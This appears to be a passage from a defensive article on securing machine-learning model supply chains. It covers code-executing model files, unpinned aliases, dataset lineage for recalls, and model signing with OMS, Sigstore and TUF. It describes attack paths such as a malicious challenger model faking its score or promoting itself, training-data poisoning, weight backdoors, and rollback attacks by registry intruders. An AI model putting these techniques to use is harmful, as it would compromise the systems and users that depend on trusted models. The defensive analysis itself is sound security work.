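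A model file that runs code is dangerous even before the model is promoted to champion, because the code runs as soon as the testing job loads the file. The attacker doesn't need the model to win the comparison, or even to work. If the company automatically tests every new version, permission to register one may be enough to run code in the testing environment, which may contain recent customer requests because the company needs realistic data for the comparison.

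The worst arrangement is for the same job to test the challenger and move the "champion" label. Malicious code in the challenger could then use the job's credentials to promote its own version. Removing the job's permission to move the label helps, but the code could still report a falsely high score to whatever program decides which version to promote.

A safer design runs the challenger in an isolated container whose credentials only let it read the model and the test questions. The container returns only the model's answers, and a separate program compares them with the correct ones, which the container never receives. Code inside the container could still return answers that the model did not produce, but it couldn't set the challenger's score directly. Restricting challengers to formats that cannot run code would remove most of this risk, but not the risk of backdoors in the weights.

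### How often projects fail to pin

Two studies measured how often programmers fail to specify a fixed version of a language model. Both treat this as a "code smell", a habit that tends to cause trouble later without being an error in itself. They focus mainly on the risk that a program's behaviour might change without warning, but the same habit helps an attacker who can change what a model's name refers to.

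*LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that reads source code and flags unpinned model calls, meaning calls that use a model name whose underlying version can change. For example, it flags "gpt-4o", which OpenAI can update, but not "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which refers to one release. The program found at least one unpinned call in 381 of 692 open-source Python projects (55%). An earlier study, *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025), found such calls in 72 of 200 projects (36%). The later study used a larger collection of projects and an extended version of the program, so the increase doesn't show that programmers have become less careful.

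In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, about 87% of the program's warnings about pinning were correct. The program examines one file at a time, so it can flag a call even when another file in the project sets a fixed version. It can also miss calls that a project makes through its own helper functions.

These figures are only a rough guide to how people use registries, because the studies also cover models that companies such as OpenAI run on their own servers. A user of such a service never receives the weights and has to trust the provider to keep a dated version unchanged. Hinds and Kammel provide closer evidence for models that people download from Hugging Face. They found that 99% of the repositories they analysed were open to silent substitution.

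Fixing the habit may take less work than the percentages suggest. In the later study, only 3.2% of the files contained unpinned calls, since most projects keep the code that contacts a model in a few places. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues recommend sending all calls through one component that accepts only fixed versions, and automatically rejecting movable names whenever someone changes the code. A company could apply the same rule to its registry by refusing any production service that loads a model by alias.

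### The cost of pinning

A pinned service misses improvements as well as attacks. If a publisher retrains a model without poisoned examples, or replaces an unsafe pickle file with safetensors, a user who pinned the earlier commit keeps the old files until someone changes the pin. A company with 300 pinned services could need 300 small edits for each new model, and people will forget some of them. A service that follows the "champion" label gets the repaired model at its next reload.

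Programs can do much of this work. Eclipse Foundation's *Security Breach in tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action*, a notice sent to a project after the 2025 attack, points out that GitHub's Dependabot can update pinned commit hashes for actions. A company could write a similar program for models. But if the program accepts every new version immediately, the services will run the latest version as if they weren't pinned. The tj-actions attacker exploited this kind of automation by hiding a commit in an update that the project merged without anyone reading it.

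Waiting a few days before accepting an update would help with many attacks. Researchers detected the tj-actions compromise by 14 March, two days after the start of the period CISA asked organisations to check, and Hugging Face disabled the Mir2k models within three days of the malicious change. A company that waited a week would have avoided both. But a backdoor in the weights could easily go unnoticed for longer. The wait also delays urgent repairs, so it makes sense to let a person approve those early.

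Pins can also break. After the Trivy attack, the people cleaning up deleted every tag of a related action, setup-trivy, except one they knew was clean. Robert notes that this stopped the automated jobs of projects that had pinned older versions. Those projects at least learned that something was wrong. A company that needs its services to keep running should store its own copy of each pinned model, with a hash to check it against.

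For most companies, the best compromise is probably to pin their most important services and use aliases for testing and less important work. Pinning every experiment would slow researchers down for little benefit. A company that wants quick central updates in production could let a release system change the pins, as long as training jobs cannot control that system.

### Dataset versions and recalling models

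A company that finds poisoned data has to work out which models were trained on it. The dataset's name alone is not much help, because datasets change. Databricks numbers each version of a table. An example program in its guide loads version 0 of a table, trains a model on it and records the table with the training run. When someone registers the model, the registry displays that link as part of the model's lineage, its record of where the model came from.

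Suppose poisoned rows entered a table at version 12, and the company removed them in version 15. If its records show which version each model was trained on, it needs to recall only those trained on versions 12, 13 and 14. If the records give only the table's name, it has to suspect every model trained on that table. It might then retrain dozens of models unnecessarily, or decide that retraining is too expensive and leave the poisoned ones running.

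The company then has to trace where each affected model went. Someone may have fine-tuned it, copied it to a production registry under a new version number, or downloaded it to a laptop. A record that links tables to models may not cover any of these. The company also needs logs of which services loaded each version, for the same reason it needs them after a rollback.

Lineage records have gaps even inside one registry. In Databricks' example, the programmer has to add a line of code to record the table, and if they forget, the link is missing. The line records the table the programmer specifies, but the training job could also have used other data. An attacker who controls the job could record a clean table and train on a poisoned one. Signing the record would let a reader detect later changes, but not whether the record was false when it was signed.

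Recalling a model from a public hub is much harder. Ajibode and colleagues found that only 15.6% of the releases they studied gave any information in the repository about their training data, and 2% linked to its source. If someone discovered poison in a popular dataset, most of the models trained on it could not be identified from their pages. The 52,227 models came from only 299 base models, an average of about 175 each, so one bad base model could require a large recall. The hub could put a warning on the base model's page, but people who had already built on the model might never return to that page.

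A company that deletes a bad version may lose the file and records it needs to investigate the attack, because neither MLflow nor Databricks can undo a deletion. MLflow's newer permissions are not much help in isolating the bad version, because they can block access to all of a model's versions but not to a single one. The company should move any aliases to a good version, save the bad files and their records somewhere that ordinary users and services can't reach, and only then delete the version from the registry.

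## Cryptographic signatures on models and datasets

Saved hashes reveal changes to a model that a company already uses, but they don't help with a new release, because the company has nothing to compare it with. A digital signature also works for files the company has never seen. The publisher creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder approved exactly those bytes.

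The main effort to sign models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's format, in which a single signature can cover a model's weights, configuration files and datasets.

### Signing and checking a model, step by step

The publisher's program first computes a hash of every file in the model's folder. Weight files can be enormous, so the program can split one into chunks C<sub>1</sub> to C<sub>n</sub>, hash each chunk, and then hash the list of results:

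H(H(C<sub>1</sub>) ‖ H(C<sub>2</sub>) ‖ … ‖ H(C<sub>n</sub>))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the pieces end to end. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 GB chunks by default and reports that this is much faster for large files than hashing each file whole.

The program then writes and signs a manifest that lists each file's path and hash, so one signature covers the whole model. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, which leaves the model unchanged and requires no special features from the registry.

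A user downloads the model and its signature file, and tells the verification program whose signature to expect. The program checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with those in the manifest, according to Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*. The user has to run this check before loading the model.

A signature should cover the whole model folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who leaves a model's weights unchanged but edits the code and metadata around them, then uploads the bundle again. A signature on the weights alone would still be valid. According to the paper, existing defences rarely cover templates and configuration files.

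### Signing with an identity instead of a long-lived key

With traditional signatures, a publisher has to keep a private key secret for years, replace it if it leaks, and tell every user about the replacement. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, spares publishers most of this work by tying each signature to an account they already have, such as a Google or Microsoft login.

The publisher's program creates a new key pair for each signature. The publisher logs in and receives a token, which the program sends to Sigstore's certificate authority with the public key. The authority returns a certificate that links the key to the publisher's identity, often an email address, and typically expires after ten minutes. The program signs the manifest, records the signature and certificate in a public log, and discards the private key, so someone who later breaks into the publisher's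 computer can't steal it.

Users can then check for a name they recognise. PyPA's *Attestation internals*, which explains a similar system for Python packages, contrasts "Alice signed for foo" with a statement that identifies the signer only by a long number.

The log accepts only additions. It combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until a single root hash remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the server supplies the neighbouring hashes along the path from that entry to the root. For a log with a billion entries, the proof contains about 30 hashes.

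This process doesn't stop anyone from signing a malicious model. The log only makes signatures visible, so a publisher can find any that someone else made in its name. It resembles Certificate Transparency, a public record of website certificates that engineers created after attackers broke into the certificate company DigiNotar in 2011. Sigstore's log helps only if somebody checks it, and Sigstore's developers advise publishers to monitor it for signatures made under their identities.

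### What an intruder in the registry can no longer do

An intruder who controls a hub's servers can't replace a signed model without alerting everyone who checks it. If the intruder changes only the weights, their hash won't match the manifest, and changing the manifest makes the publisher's signature invalid. The intruder could sign a new manifest under another identity, but a user who expects the publisher's identity will get an error. Deleting the signature won't fool users who refuse unsigned models.

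This protection depends on users learning the signer's correct identity from somewhere the intruder doesn't control. IBM signs its Granite models and publishes the address to check for, granite.preview@ibm.com, on its own website. An intruder who compromised Hugging Face could not change that page.

Nvidia's instructions are weaker in this respect. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the company's certificate from NGC, the same catalogue that serves the models. An intruder with full control of NGC could supply a false certificate with a false model, and the check would succeed. Users who had saved the certificate earlier would be safe.

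Users of signing tools still have to find out whom to trust. In *Best practices for signature verifcation*, a post to a security mailing list, Josefsson (2026) complained that PGP, an older signing system, at least tries to distribute public keys, while its newer competitors have given up. This seems a little harsh on Sigstore, which can tie a signature to an email address, because an address is easier to recognise than a key. But a user still has to know which address IBM, for example, uses. If the user checks only that a model has a valid signature, one from a stranger's address will pass. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) has users decide whether they trust an identity before they check its signature.

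### Valid signatures on harmful models

An attacker who takes over a publisher's account can sign models as that publisher. Sigstore's short-lived keys don't prevent this, because the attacker can log in and get a new key. The false signature will appear in Sigstore's log, but nobody can delete it, and it will continue to verify. The publisher has to either warn users to reject that file or start signing under a new identity.

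The risk is greater if the hub vouches for its users' identities. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest this because publishers already log in to upload their models, so the hub could sign each upload automatically. But a thief who stole the key the hub uses to vouch for those identities, much as the July intruder stole one of Hugging Face's token-signing keys, could sign models in any publisher's name. Publishers could still find the forged signatures in the log, though perhaps only after users had loaded the models. A hub that let strangers register abandoned account names would also need to stop them from inheriting the old owners' signing identities.

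Signatures don't help if the model was already bad when the publisher signed it. Google's (2025) guarantee for signed models assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. But even if a laboratory's computers are perfectly secure, it could unknowingly train on 250 poisoned documents and sign a model with a backdoor. The people behind the malicious uploads of 2026 could also have signed their own files. A signature would have exposed the fake Privacy Filter only to users who knew to expect OpenAI as the signer.

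Many users won't check a model's signature, so it won't protect them. Nvidia's instructions for checking involve installing a tool, downloading the signature separately, fetching the certificate and running a command. Companies can automate the check, and Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that validates signed models in a cluster. OpenSSF recommends checking a signature when a publisher uploads a model, when a company chooses it for an application, and when someone builds another model from it.

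### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose a laboratory signs version 1 of a model in March, discovers a backdoor in May, and releases a clean version 2. An intruder in the registry can answer every request for the newest version with version 1, which still has matching hashes and a genuine signature.

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for secure software updates that dates from 2009. Its *Security* document distinguishes two attacks of this kind. In a rollback attack, the attacker gives users files older than those they have already seen. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps giving users the files they already have, so they never learn about an update. In the example, users who already have version 2 suffer a rollback, and those who still have version 1 suffer a freeze.

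The Update Framework (TUF) uses signatures that expire to certify which files are current. Its specification divides the signing among four roles with separate keys.

| Role | What its keys sign |
| --- | --- |
| Root | The list of keys that users should trust for the other roles |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of approved files |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets list |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot |

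An automated process renews the timestamp regularly. If each timestamp lasts a day, an intruder who replays the records from March can fool users for at most a day before their software reports that the information is out of date. The software also stores the version numbers it has seen and rejects lower ones. Many model services start in a new container each time and keep no record of earlier versions, so they would depend mainly on the expiry dates.

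The timestamp key has to be on a connected machine, where an intruder might steal it. With that key alone, the intruder could make an old snapshot look current until the snapshot's own signature expired. The intruder couldn't approve a new file without the targets keys, which the publisher keeps offline. A role can also require signatures from several keys, such as three of five, so that one stolen key isn't enough.

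The drawback of expiry is that an outage that stops the renewals looks much like an attack. TUF leaves the response to the software that uses it, so a company has to decide whether its services should stop or keep using the model they have. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls regular renewals by far the most controversial part of the design, because they address a fairly narrow threat.

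The OMS format, as Maruseac and colleagues describe it, includes file hashes, optional annotations and a signature, but no expiry date or statement of which version is current. A publisher could provide both by distributing a short list of current models through TUF. Companies that pin their models are already safe from rollbacks.

### The case for signing now

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that open models face serious supply-chain risks, some of which attackers already exploit, and so hubs should deploy defences urgently. They compare a model to software, with the training data corresponding roughly to the components a program depends on, the training code to its source code, and training to the build process. Software developers have had to defend each of these stages, and they cite similar attacks on machine learning. In one 2024 case, ByteDance reportedly fired an intern for interfering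 with a training process.

Signing addresses only some of the attacks on this list. It protects users if someone uploads an unauthorised version or compromises the hub, but it would not have stopped the intern. The researchers acknowledge that it may be impossible to prevent such attacks altogether, so they aim to make tampering detectable.

They consider three objections: that other problems are more urgent, that machine learning tools change too quickly for a standard to last, and that checking such large files takes too many resources. On the second, they reply that hubs can add signatures without changing the frameworks people use to build models. This reply is fairly convincing because the signing tool treats every format as ordinary files.

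To answer the objection about cost, they measured how long signing takes on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory.

| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash and sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gemma-2b | 14 GB | 1.4 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 GB | 1.5 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 2.8 minutes |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes |

Hashing takes up nearly all of the time for the larger models, and the user has to repeat it to verify them. The rest of the verification takes about 6 milliseconds. Verifying most models takes negligible time on a machine like this, though a laptop would be slower. For the largest, it takes about as long as downloading the files at 10 gigabits per second. A company that starts many copies of such a model might prefer to verify it once and then restrict who can change the verified copy.

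Signing seems worth doing now because it has to be in place before a breach like the July intrusion to be useful, especially as it takes so little effort. The objection about urgency is still harder to dismiss, since there is no confirmed public case of tampering with a widely used model, and signing does little to stop malicious uploads from new accounts. The researchers also built the tool they recommend, so they have an interest in seeing it adopted.

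Experience with package registries suggests that voluntary signing won't spread far. PyPI let people upload PGP signatures with Python packages until 2023, but few did, and users couldn't verify many of the signatures. Maven Central, an index of Java packages, requires all publishers to sign. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose signing by default during upload, which would avoid having to persuade each publisher.

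### Signing datasets that change

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) proposed a system in which the creator of a dataset signs its manifest with a certificate. The paper predicted that users would easily identify signers because there were relatively few machine learning datasets and models. That reason is weaker now that Hugging Face hosts millions of them.

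A bigger difficulty is that any change to a dataset invalidates its signature. Suppose a company adds customer conversations to a training dataset every night. If a person signs each version, that person has to either review thousands of conversations a day or sign without reading them. If an automated job signs each version, an intruder who takes over the job can add poisoned conversations and get a valid signature. TUF's delegation would limit the damage, because the company could trust the job's key only for the nightly files.

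*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that fine-tuning may alter only some of a model's parameters, and calls for methods that re-measure and re-sign just those. It also notes that there is no efficient way to link signed statements about training data to the models later derived from that data.

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a partial solution, in which a laboratory commits to its training data without publishing it. For each document D, the laboratory uses a secret key to compute a position in a large tree of hashes, and stores H(D, r) there. The random number r prevents outsiders from guessing the document from its hash. The laboratory then publishes the root hash of the tree. If researchers later discover a poisoned document, they can ask whether the laboratory trained on it. The laboratory proves where the document would be in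 the tree and whether that position is occupied, without revealing anything about the other documents.

In the researchers' tests, committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each later proof took tens of microseconds. That is fast enough for a laboratory to make a new commitment for each version of a dataset. But the method finds only exact matches, so it would be much less useful against an attacker who varied the wording of each poisoned document. It also doesn't prove that the laboratory trained on the data it committed to. Cryptographic proofs of training exist for some models, but nobody has shown that they can scale to large ones.

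### Signed statements about how a model was made

Publishers can also sign a provenance attestation, a statement about how they made an artifact. For a model, it might identify the training code, the dataset's hash and the system that ran the job. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) sets guidelines for this kind of evidence in ordinary software. OpenSSF is working with the Coalition for Secure AI to extend OMS, its model-signing specification, with details such as training data sources and hardware.

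Companies could use these statements to recall models after a poisoning incident. On PyPI, a specific release workflow in a GitHub repository can sign an attestation. An attacker who stole only a developer's PyPI password could not sign as that workflow, but someone who could change the workflow's code might be able to.

If a publisher lies about its training data in a signed statement, the Coalition for Secure AI says users should trust that publisher less in future. This gives honest companies a reason to be careful, but it won't deter an attacker who plans to abandon the signing identity after one use.

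### Who signs and who verifies

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025, and says it was the first major model hub to do so. It uses its own signature even when another company trained the model. For example, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in the catalogue has a "Signed" badge, which shows that Nvidia published those files but not that Meta approved them. Users have to run the full signature check themselves.

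Kaggle has experimented with automatic model signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signed models under the uploader's Kaggle identity, verified the signatures and displayed the result. Users could also verify a model themselves, which matters because an intruder who controlled the site could presumably mark any model as signed.

Hugging Face lets publishers sign commits with GPG, a program that uses PGP keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of the hub's models used this feature. Publishers can also add an OMS signature file to a repository themselves. Nvidia signs all its own models in its catalogue, and if it completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it will also own a far larger hub where signing has been rare.

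OpenSSF's case study lists NGC and Kaggle as integrations, but not MLflow. A company can still sign a model folder before registering it in MLflow and verify the files before loading them. MLflow uses the term "model signature" for a description of a model's inputs and outputs, not for a cryptographic signature.

Signing is useful only if users verify the models they download, and neither Nvidia nor OpenSSF reports how many do. This makes verification much harder to document than signing.

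### What governments recommend

Agencies from eight countries, including Australia, Japan, the UK and the US, issued joint guidance on AI supply chains on 6 March 2026. The New Zealand cybersecurity agency's copy, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, recommends checking data with hashes and digital signatures, but warns that these do not reveal changes made before publication. It also asks organisations to validate models when they retrieve them and to keep an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a revision added advice on quarantining outside data and testing whether models behave as expected.

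The agencies write that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data, but they do not name any affected dataset or model. They let organisations decide which measures to prioritise, so the guidance does not require cryptographic signatures.

Earlier guidance from the US and three allies was more specific about signatures. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) advises organisations to sign the original version of a dataset and to have anyone who later changes it sign the revised version. It also recommends an append-only, signed record of changes, and asks model developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data.

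The NSA and its partners recommend that these signatures resist attacks by quantum computers. Sigstore's default method, ECDSA P-256, does not, so a publisher who uses the default settings would not meet that recommendation.
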